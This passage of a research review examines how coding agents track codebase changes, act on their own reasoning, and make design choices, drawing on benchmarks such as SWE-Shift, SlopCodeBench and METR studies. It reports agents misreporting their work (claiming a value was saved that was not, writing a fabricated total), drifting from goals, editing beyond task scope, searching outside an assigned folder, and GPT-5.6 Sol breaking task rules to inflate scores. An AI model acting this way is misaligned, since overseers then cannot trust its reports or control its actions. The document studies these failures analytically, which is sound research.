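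Newer models handle simple updates well. On 96 planning problems whose requirements changed along the way, four reasoning models each chose the best action 88 to 95 times. Newer models had far more trouble with logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 places. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right final state for 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18, though nine of Opus's answers hit the length limit. Both were right all 40 times when given the final state directly. But following 2,048 dependent moves tests long calculation as well as updating, and a coding agent could write a short script to do it.

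### Remembering its own edits

The agent itself makes most of the changes to the codebase in a typical run. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes with 100 tasks that reorganise code across several files of well-known Python projects. The reference solutions change 4.3 files on average. GPT-4 in the SWE-agent harness solved 12% of the tasks when the instructions were vague and 27% when they named every file to edit. A programmer with five minutes per task solved 87% when given moderately detailed instructions.

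Gautam and colleagues also combined tasks that the agent had already solved into groups of three. The agent solved none of the combined tasks. It may have lost track of what it had done, but small independent errors adding up over a longer task could also explain the result.

The harness caused some of the forgetting. Runs lasted 58.5 actions on average, and SWE-agent showed the model only the last five observations. When Gautam and colleagues added a running summary of all the agent's edits, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 43.9% relative to the original agent. They give conflicting accounts of whether the improved agent used GPT-4, like the original, or the newer GPT-4o, so part of the gain may come from the model.

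If most of it came from the summary, the agent could use a record of its work when it had one, which supports the missing-facts explanation for this kind of failure. This is weaker evidence about current agents, whose models are much stronger and whose harnesses often keep far more of the record.

### When someone else changes the project

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether coding agents revise their picture of a codebase. An agent starts on a repair, and partway through, the harness saves its history and files, then continues the run twice from that point. Something relevant changes in only one of the two runs: a colleague edits the code, a tool stops accepting the old commands, the user revises the goal, or a test result goes out of date. The benchmark has 120 such scenarios, with the change arriving at nine different points.

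All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed copies and 24.79% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. Both were among the strongest models available in October 2026, so better models have not removed the problem.

The size of the drop needs careful interpretation because the changed copies also had to pass extra checks. In one case, the agent's repair passed the original tests but failed because the agent hadn't rechecked a source of current evidence after editing. It had also edited more than the task allowed. All 17 systems scored zero on the scenarios with outdated evidence and on those in which a tool or session changed. Since the systems differ widely in ability, the checks may be stricter than the work requires.

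Agents did much better when the change was in the code itself. For these scores, Huang and colleagues count a success only if both copies succeed or the agent had already finished before the change. Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 60.8% when a user had edited the implementation, and GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3% on indirect changes by a collaborator. These results suggest that the best agents can often revise their picture of a program, and that the low overall scores come largely from other kinds of change.

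Agents still make mistakes that an up-to-date picture should prevent. In a task from the web framework Django, a collaborator added a way to control when certain database operations may be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the addition and used it, but then removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed.

Outdated history seems to be part of the difficulty. For five of the weaker systems, Huang and colleagues added three kinds of help in turn: a notice that something had changed, a fresh view of the current state, and the removal of all dialogue from before the change. Together these raised the success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, and in four of the five systems the largest gain came from removing the old dialogue. If the agents had only lacked the new facts, receiving them should have helped most. The result fits the findings of Guo and colleagues, whose models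 had the current value but still answered with an old one. Even with all three, no system succeeded more than 17.54% of the time.

*SWE-Touch* (2026) uses a narrower design that would make the cause of a failure easier to identify. While the agent works, a simulated user makes a small edit that conflicts with the repair, so even the correct patch fails unless the agent deals with the edit. In the order-import program, a colleague might give the nightly feed its own validator while the agent is adding its check to `validate`. An agent that rereads `stages.json` would see that partner orders no longer pass through `validate`, and the finished program's behaviour would show whether the agent had taken this into account.

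Sometimes the tools give the agent an outdated picture. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) points out that the sources a harness draws on don't all update at once after an edit. One answer can then combine facts from two versions of the project. If a search finds the new `stages.json` but an index of the code still describes the old one, the agent may form a picture of a program that never existed. Before blaming the model for an outdated belief, researchers therefore need to check what its tools returned.

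### Losing the goal

An agent also has to remember the purpose of its task. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent's behaviour departs over time from the goal it was given. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up through actions that each look reasonable. For example, an agent trying to keep negative quantities out of the database might find that the upload test fails and correct how the program reads spreadsheets. It might then stop when the test passes, forgetting about negative quantities from the nightly feed.

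Gautam and colleagues saw something similar in *RefactorBench*. When the harness rejected an edit, it returned a message of about 1,466 tokens, containing two blocks of code and a list of errors. After a long struggle with such messages, some agents ended the run as soon as they had fixed the error, as though fixing it had been the task.

An agent that drifts from a constraint may still remember it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave agents features to build and a constraint to respect. It identifies three likely factors in the violations: how well the constraint fits the model's own values, pressure to abandon it, and the amount of accumulated context. Only the last suggests a memory problem.

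The record of earlier work can also lead an agent away from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing a simulated investment fund mostly kept to their goal under direct pressure, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. The experiment involved trading, not programming, but coding agents also take over unfinished work. Asking such an agent to state its goal when it departs from it would be a simple way to check whether it seems to have lost the goal or can still state it while acting against it.

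## Whether agents act on what they have worked out

Suppose an agent writes "Both routes pass through `validate`, so the check belongs there" and then puts its check in `validate`. The diagnosis is correct and the edit matches it but may not depend on it. The agent could have chosen `validate` because of its name and written the sentence to justify that choice. In that case, it would have made the same edit even if partner orders took another route.

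To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the text in the agent's context, as they do on hidden states. If they changed its notes to say that partner orders bypass `validate`, an agent that relies on the notes should look for another place to make its edit. Changing an unrelated note should not affect where it makes the edit.

Researchers first noticed mismatches between agents' reasoning and their actions by reading trajectories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, lists such mismatches among 14 kinds of failure in systems of several cooperating models. A mismatch shows that the reasoning didn't control that action, but the two can match even when the reasoning wasn't in control.

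### Changing the state and watching the action

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, ran this kind of test on short decisions. Each prompt describes a situation and includes a recorded state. The state can hold reasons, memories, long-term commitments and vetoes (constraints that forbid an action). The model replies with a code for its choice, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Jia fixed the correct answers beforehand, kept them out of the prompt, and changed one part of the state at a time.

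| Change to the state | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Option A |
| The decisive reason now favours B | Option B |
| An earlier commitment conflicts with A | Recall the commitment |
| A hard constraint rules out A | Veto |
| A long-term commitment supports A | Option A |
| An irrelevant cue appears | Option A |

The score for each part of the state is

B = P(correct answer after a relevant change) − P(changed answer after an irrelevant cue)

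An agent that follows every relevant change and ignores every irrelevant one scores 1. Over 57,816 answers, an agent with all its components scored 0.973 for reasons and 0.989 for vetoes. Without the reasons component, its score for reasons fell to −0.044, and without the veto component, its score for vetoes fell to −0.008. But the prompt also contained a rule about the disabled component, so part of each drop may come from the model following that rule.

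Tests on four small open models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Mistral, do not rely on this comparison. When Jia replaced the decisive information with information from a different case, accuracy fell by an average of 89.5 percentage points. Removing all the decisive information reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. A milder deletion lowered the four models' accuracy by only 4.1 points on average, probably because it left enough of the decisive information in the prompt. An experimenter who deletes one note and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the agent was ignoring what the note said.

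In another test, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max answered every question correctly when they saw only the decisive field. When that field came from another case, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. Even an incorrect written state can evidently control a model's choice.

These interventions show that the text caused the answers, which a trajectory alone can't show. But they provide little evidence about conclusions that an agent reaches by itself. Jia supplied the state, and the decisive field could contain the code for the correct action, so the model sometimes had only to copy it. The agents that succeeded with an invented library had likewise been given its rules. In a real repair, the agent has to work out that both routes share `validate`, remember this and recognise that it determines where the check should go.

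### Finding the file to repair

Jia then applied the method to 300 problem reports from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had to name the files that needed repair. An answer counted as a success if at least one of its top three files was in the reference repair and the answer broke no basic rule, such as naming a file that doesn't exist.

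Jia built a state from the problem report, the list of files and the results of a search, then gave each model several versions of it to answer from. Jia scrambled the state in one version, removed it in another and added an irrelevant cue in a third. The pattern of answers gave a binding score for each of 1,800 pairs of model and report. Jia first predicted success from other information, including the model's identity, the quality of the search results, the model's stated confidence and the length of its explanation, with an AUC of 0.873. Adding the binding score raised the AUC to 0.935.

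The score therefore helps predict which answers are right, but this part of the evidence is a correlation. Clear clues in a report could lead a model both to follow the relevant state and to find the file. The two measures may also overlap, because Jia counted following a scrambled state as a broken rule, which made the answer unsuccessful by definition.

Jia also tried a guard based on binding. It cut the rate of broken rules by 18.4 percentage points but raised the rate of successful answers by only 1.2 points, so it was much better at preventing invalid answers than at finding the right file. The main test only required models to name files, so it doesn't show whether a model with a high score writes better patches.

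### Reasons that look right

An agent's explanation can look convincing even if the agent wrote it after making its choice. Jia studied this by having different versions of an agent fill in the same form, with fields for reasons, memories, vetoes and the final action. Some versions wrote their reasons after choosing the action, and others received random reasons or reasons from another case. The score measured how closely the fields were tied to the action, from 0 to 1. The full agent scored 0.500, and these other versions all scored 0.

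The zeros are less informative than they appear because they partly result from the scoring rules. The scoring program was given the source of each field and marked down reasons that the agent had written afterwards. Three annotators who didn't know which version they were reading also agreed closely on which reasons looked like later additions. Their agreement shows that they judged by similar signs, though those signs may not have been reliable.

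It is safer to conclude that a completed form is no evidence that its contents guided the choice. This matters for coding agents because many harnesses prompt them for a plan before each action. The plan may help the agent, but its presence in the record is little evidence that it did.

### How often agents reason about what code does

Records of real programming work can at least show how often agents think through a program's behaviour. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, call this code reasoning and define it as reasoning, before the agent takes its next action, about how a piece of a program will behave when it runs. "If the feed sends −3, `validate` finds a customer and a known product, so it accepts the order" would count, but "I should open `rules.py` next" would not.

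The study covered 7,955 trajectories from six harnesses on three versions of SWE-bench. Claude Fable 5 sorted the agents' reasoning and wrote search patterns to find similar passages. This method found code reasoning in 66.95% of trajectories. Three people checked a sample and confirmed code reasoning in 59 of 60 trajectories labelled as having it, but also found it in 7 of 60 labelled as lacking it, so the true share may be closer to 70%. It could be higher for OpenAI's models, whose full reasoning isn't public.

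Agents solved 69.84% of tasks when they reasoned about the code in this way and 50.81% when they did not. Task difficulty is an unlikely cause of this gap, because agents used code reasoning more often on hard tasks (70.5%) than on easy ones (63.9%). Differences between models are a more plausible cause, because the data combine 14 pairings of model and harness, and a stronger model could both explain its reasoning more often and write better patches. When Liu and colleagues tested four harnesses separately, the link between code reasoning and success was very strong in mini-SWE-agent but only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in the other three.

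Two of their examples show what can go wrong. In the first, the web browser qutebrowser crashed when its settings contained the wrong type of data. One function called eight others that each needed a fix, and the bug report described a crash while "iterating over settings values". Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 wrote tests for the seven functions that iterate over values but missed the eighth, which crashes for a slightly different reason. The agent had found the right part of the program, but it apparently followed the report's wording instead of tracing each function.

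In the second, mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax-M3 had to add a function that raises an error when it runs in a program's parent process. The agent wrote a nearly correct version with a wrong condition, spent 14 steps failing to set up a test, and submitted the patch untested. It evidently knew that the patch still needed checking but didn't act on that knowledge. Tracing the condition by hand might have exposed the error without a test. Liu and colleagues also built an agent that has to trace code this way at every stage, which tests the value of code reasoning more directly than the correlation does.

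### Successful and failed runs on the same task

*Beyond Resolution Rates* makes a fairer comparison, between successful and failed runs on the same task. It covers 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

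The extra steps may not have caused the success, since the comparison controls for the task but not for the agent. Strong models may both take more steps and solve more tasks. The paper's findings about how agents spend their steps have the same problem. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that devoted more of their steps to testing (0.50), but these correlations compare 19 agents with one another, not runs on the same task. For example, Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved almost 80%, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

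One pair of runs shows that an agent can locate a problem and then fail at the mechanics of editing. The task needed a one-line repair, and both agents used the same harness and took almost the same number of steps. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it. GPT-4 also found the correct file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests.

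The hardest tasks include 12 that no agent solved, though each needs at most ten changed lines in a single file. The researchers read the best agents' trajectories and found that the agents had located the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. The researchers judged that in 10 of the 12 tasks, the agent had made its repair at the wrong level of the program.

In one of these tasks, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. If a program saves the figure and reloads it, the library doubles the resolution again. The reference fix adds three lines that restore the original resolution before saving. The best agent understood that the resolution was doubling, but it changed four display files to prevent the doubling instead of correcting the saved value.

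This was probably an incomplete diagnosis rather than a failure to act on a correct one, because the agent knew where the wrong number came from but not which part of the library should have dealt with it. The researchers also had the reference repair in front of them when they judged these cases, and a different repair can sometimes be valid. Some of these 12 tasks may also have faulty tests, as many of the tasks in OpenAI's audit did.

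Another of the 12 failures is better evidence that an agent had knowledge it didn't use. An agent working on Django wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it, much like the agents in *Coherence Collapse* that spoiled their own edits.

### Tool use outside programming

The correct action in an office task is often simpler than a software repair, so it is easier to see where an agent acts against what it knows. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories by hand. Three models attempted each of ten tasks 30 times. The tasks included creating folders, copying specific lines from a long file, calculating totals from spreadsheets and querying a database. Each agent had 29 tools and at most 20 rounds.

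The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025 and run without extended reasoning. Current models are much stronger, so the failure rates are dated. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the benchmark. The trajectories are still clear examples of how failures unfold.

Roig identifies four recurring patterns. Agents acted before checking, for instance by guessing the names of database tables. They replaced missing items with plausible alternatives. They used irrelevant data because it was present. They also broke down during longer work, producing invalid commands or repeating the same text endlessly.

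One run by Granite shows several things going wrong in turn. The agent had to add up the orders from one region, using spreadsheet files:

1. It tried to calculate the total in Python, but its code failed several times because it wrote the line breaks incorrectly. One of the failed programs simply added 123.45 and 67.89.
2. It then ran a program that only printed "Hello World". This worked, which showed that Python was available and that the fault was in the agent's own code.
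3. Instead of correcting the code, it wrote 191.34 to the answer file and finished.

Roig suggests that the agent concluded it couldn't use Python properly and estimated the answer from the data. But the agent's answer, 191.34, is exactly the sum of the two numbers in the failed program. In another run of this task, single orders were worth tens of thousands, so the two numbers were probably placeholders. The agent had just gathered the evidence it needed to fix its code but didn't use it.

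A run by Llama contains a smaller mismatch. The agent had to save a total with a decimal point but wrote 306765. It opened the file to check, saw 306765, and left it unchanged, but its final message said it had saved the required 306765.0.

### What the failures point to

The table uses three labels for the failures in the trajectories. A failure is a "missing task model" if the agent never worked out something the task required, an "unused task model" if the agent worked it out but did not act on it, and a "slip in execution" if the agent chose a suitable action but carried it out wrongly.

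| Failure | Example | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before looking | Granite queried tables whose names it had guessed | Missing model, which one look at the database would have supplied |
| Following the wording of a report | Claude Code tested seven functions out of eight | Missing model of the eighth function |
| Misreading what data means | DeepSeek multiplied order totals by product prices | Wrong model, perhaps because the column was called `ORDER_AMT` |
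| Repairing the wrong level | An agent changed how Matplotlib displays figures, not how it saves them | Incomplete model of the library |
| Leaving out stated requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna edited 15 of the 23 places that needed changes | Unclear: the requirements were in the context, but the agent may not have taken them in |
| Submitting without a needed test | MiniMax-M3 gave up after 14 steps | Wrong model of one condition, and unused knowledge that the patch needed checking |
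| Abandoning a correct repair | An agent reversed its work on a Django task | Unused model, unless the repair was a lucky guess |
| Producing invalid code or commands | GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors; Granite left out the same bracket for 19 rounds | Slip, followed by a failure to use the error messages |
| Saving something other than intended | Llama wrote 306765 and reported 306765.0 | Slip, which the agent then failed to notice |

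Most of these labels come from reading the record of a finished run, and an intervention can show that they are wrong. On one database task, DeepSeek sometimes searched for a company, found that it wasn't there and used the figures of a company with a similar name, often describing the substitution openly. This looks like an agent failing to use its working model of the task, because it had established that the company was missing and then answered as if a different one would do.

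But the instructions hadn't said what to do about missing companies. In another version of the task, Roig told the agent to examine the database first and to answer 0 if a company wasn't there. DeepSeek's average success rate over eight sets of 30 attempts rose from 52.92% to 87.50%. Because Roig added both instructions at once, the overall gain doesn't show how much each one helped. However, the confusion over missing companies almost disappeared, and most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instructions didn't mention. DeepSeek had mainly lacked a rule for what to do when it found that a company was missing, and it followed the rule once it was given one.

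## How agents decide questions of design and purpose

DeepSeek mishandled missing companies because its instructions left a question open. The request to reject negative quantities in the order-import program leaves at least three questions open.

The agent has to decide where the responsibility belongs. It can put the check in `quantity.py`, which covers one route, or in `validate`, which covers both. It also has to decide which source to trust when two disagree, such as when the project's written guide says that each route must check its own orders, but the working code does its checking in `rules.py`. Another decision is whether to proceed when it doesn't know something essential. If partner shops might report returns as negative quantities, the agent can add the check anyway, add it and state its assumption, or stop and ask.

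The visible test can't settle any of these questions, so researchers have used other evidence, such as measures of a program's structure, the opinions of people who maintain real projects and, for research questions, the opinions of scientists who had already worked on them.

### Building on earlier choices

A check in the wrong place may cause no problems until someone adds a third route. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents must build on their own earlier choices. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new description of what the program must do and its own code from the stage before. It doesn't see its earlier conversation or the tests.

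One problem requires a tool that searches source code. The tool handles only Python files at first, then also JavaScript and C++ at the second stage, and Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it later. The problem descriptions cover only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code. Each stage starts a new session, so the agent's design carries over only through its files.

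None of the fifteen models tested passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages. At 66.8% of stages, it passed all the tests of behaviour that the description states or shows.

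Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code's structure changed. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch. They then give each function f a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of a program's mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. Splitting the large function into several simple ones would reduce erosion to 0. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

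Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It had a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one shared routine would have been enough. This repetition is a small example of what Naur called amorphous additions.

Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those projects. The comparison is rough, because no human programmers attempted the 36 problems. The growth per step isn't comparable either, since each stage adds a whole feature, while a commit in a real project may change only a few lines. The standard prompt also contained only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies, so agents had little reason to prepare for later stages.

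When Orlanski and colleagues used a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so it could evidently write better-organised code when asked. In most cases, though, the code still deteriorated from stage to stage, and GPT-5.5's share of perfect stages fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other GPT models did not improve on that measure either.

This casts some doubt on erosion as a measure of design, since cleaner code should be easier to extend. But the problems have at most eight stages, which may be too few for the benefit to appear. The formula also doesn't measure whether a responsibility is in the right place. If an agent copied the quantity check into both `quantity.py` and `feed.py`, erosion would hardly change.

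Agents passed all the tests of stated behaviour 64.6% of the time at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Their own poor design choices in earlier stages may have caused the drop, or the later stages may simply be harder. Giving some agents a well-designed program to extend at a late stage would show how much of the drop comes from earlier choices.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can judge a patch in ways a formula can't. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches from five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

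They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being of poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Only the last reason mainly concerns design. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many rejections were for functional errors, not style. In those cases the maintainers caught bugs that the tests had missed, so the overall figure overstates how often agents made bad design decisions.

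METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems, and doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. OpenAI observes that people wrote these problem reports for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Much of a change's purpose may emerge in those exchanges, and an agent would then have to infer it from the report. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

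### One developer's account

Lalit Maganti, the developer who contrasted implementation with design, describes his whole project in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026). He spent about 250 hours building syntaqlite, a set of tools for people who write queries for the SQLite database. His account is one practitioner's testimony, but it is detailed and draws on his journal, coding transcripts and commit history.

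In January he left almost all the design and coding to Claude Code. By the end of the month he had a working parser (the component that identifies a query's structure), a formatter and more than 500 tests. When he read the code closely, he found functions scattered across unrelated files, some of them thousands of lines long, and decided the code was too fragile to extend. He threw it away and started again, making the design decisions himself and reviewing every change. He released the tools in mid-March.

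The tests had falsely reassured Maganti. Several times during the first attempt, he thought of a new test case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong. He also spent several days manually fixing syntaqlite's public interface, the functions that other programmers would call. He attributes the agents' poor work on it to the lack of any test for whether an interface is pleasant to use.

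His two attempts are not a controlled comparison. For the second, he switched most of the code to another programming language, reviewed it much more strictly and had the lessons of the first to guide him. He also blames himself for postponing design decisions, which he did because agents made it easy to reorganise code later. He says the project exists because of AI, since he had wanted to build it for eight years and never started.

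Maganti found agents least useful when he didn't know what he wanted. In the early weeks he followed them into designs that "collapsed under scrutiny". The missing-facts explanation explains little of this, because nobody had yet decided the purpose an agent would need to know.

### When a written standard contradicts the code

More often, someone has written down what they want, but the code does something else. Mohammadi and colleagues set up such conflicts in a project whose `STYLE.md` file contained ten rules, such as how to round money, whether times should include a time zone, and how to name functions. The existing code broke either four of the rules or all ten. Agents then wrote a series of new functions, and a script checked whether each one followed the written rules or the existing code.

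In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every contested rule. The trials covered three models in one harness and a second harness with a different design. In some trials, the researchers reversed the two sources, so that the document required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. Agents still followed the document, for example by storing money in a form prone to rounding errors, so general knowledge of good programming can't explain the result.

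In a second experiment, the code always showed the better practice and only the document varied. Each condition had ten trials.

| What the agent had besides the code | Decisions scored | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse practice | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an out-of-date standard is worse than none. With no document to follow (the middle row), agents copied the practice in the existing code only a third of the time. A simple version of the pattern-matching explanation predicts much more copying, unless the agents hadn't read the modules that used the practice or had stronger habits from training.

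### Is deference an error?

Following the document was often the reasonable choice, because people write a standard to tell others what to do, while existing code only shows what someone did, perhaps before the standard existed. A new employee who found the two in conflict would probably follow the standard too.

The agents may largely have been following instructions. Mohammadi and colleagues mention that in a discarded version of the condition without a standard, every task still included an instruction to reread the standard. The tasks in the other conditions may have contained the same instruction. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they acknowledge that it can't separate the effect of the document's authority from the effects of its format or the order in which agents read the sources.

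Obedience is less of an excuse when the rule does harm. An odd naming rule does little damage, but an agent should ask about a rule that produces wrong totals before applying it. Mohammadi and colleagues report that no agent edited either source to remove the contradiction, but not whether any agent pointed it out to the user. An agent that wrote "the guide and the code disagree about money, and I have followed the guide" would have noticed the conflict and made a defensible choice, while one that said nothing might never have compared the two.

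The same applies to a guide that requires each route in the order-import program to check its own orders. An agent that follows it will put the new check in two places. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the team still wants the rule followed. The agent can't learn that from the six files, but it can tell the user about the conflict.

### Saying that something is missing

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested what agents do when they can't get a fact they need. They deleted every file that held a required value, so no agent could do the task correctly. They checked whether the agent said in its final message that it was blocked or asked for the value.

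| Model and harness | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file itself | Otherwise carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |

The four Claude models used the same harness, so the range from one report to eight must come from the models or from chance, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Haiku's rate was also stable, at 13.5% in a separate set of 96 trials. The other two results are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran only in its own harness. The result for GLM-5.2 is particularly uncertain because opencode searched for files outside its assigned folder in a related experiment.

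Eight trials also leave a lot of room for error. A model with a 70% chance of reporting the problem in each trial would have about a 6% chance of reporting it in all eight. The scoring may be unfair to some of the agents that carried on, because one that invented a value and said so would apparently count the same as one that hid the fact.

A deleted file is an obvious gap, because the agent looks for a value the task needs and can't find it. The gap in the order-import program is much harder to notice, because an agent has to think of returns before it can realize that it doesn't know how shops report them. Opus's perfect record shows that it will stop at a gap it has found, which is a different ability from noticing a less obvious one.

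An agent also shouldn't stop to ask about every uncertainty. Nearly every programming task involves unconfirmed assumptions, and an agent that asked about all of them would be little use. It should weigh the likelihood and harm of a wrong guess against the time it takes to ask. Answering a question about returns takes the user a minute, while a wrong guess could make the shop lose legitimate records every night.

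### Research questions without a test

Scientific research tests these judgements over a longer period, because researchers have to decide what evidence would answer a question and when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the expected data.

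An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. For each question, an author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. The reviewers gave the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people running the study fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research.

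The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and the conclusions the agents drew from them. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the paper's, but the agents rejected them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

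They also received good criticism. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications in response, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

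Missing facts are unlikely to explain these failures, because the reviews contained the most important objections. But they also contained many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. To decide which objection undermines a whole project, an agent needs some idea of what the project is for, much as it needs to know why the shop wants to reject negative quantities before it can tell that the nightly feed matters.

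Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at research. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. However, the scores were well below the level for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw many of the same faults, although this agent found a more realistic dataset.

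The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own way of answering the questions. They had spent months on the work, and nobody tested what human researchers could do in six days. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had got nowhere, which may have pushed them towards weak negative findings. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on their first ideas.

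### Understanding the purpose and pursuing it

An agent that puts its check in `quantity.py` may have overlooked the partner feed, or it may have known about the feed and stopped because the visible test passed. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests can learn to treat them as its goal, even when it could say what the user wanted. The patch looks the same in both cases, so bad design decisions are weaker evidence of poor understanding than they seem.

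A June report by METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much rule-breaking can affect a measurement. METR tested the model on software tasks to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if rule-breaking attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice. Counting them as successes made it roughly ten times longer. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

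When a model breaks the rules on a task, its score can't show whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, but counting it as a success rewards an unwanted result. The attempt also doesn't show whether the model misread the rule or understood and ignored it.

Researchers could investigate this by changing how agents expect people to judge their work. They would give two groups of agents the same order-import program and the same request, but tell one group that the visible test decides the result and the other that a maintainer will judge whether the change does what the shop needs. If the second group put the check in `validate` more often, the first group's mistakes must have come partly from what those agents were trying to achieve. The second instruction might also make agents read more files, so the researchers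 would need to compare agents that had opened the same files before editing.

SlopCodeBench comes close to this experiment by varying its prompts. Asking for cleaner code reduced GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, so much of the original untidiness reflected the model's aims rather than the limits of its ability. The code still got worse over later stages, which is harder to explain this way because the instruction still applied.

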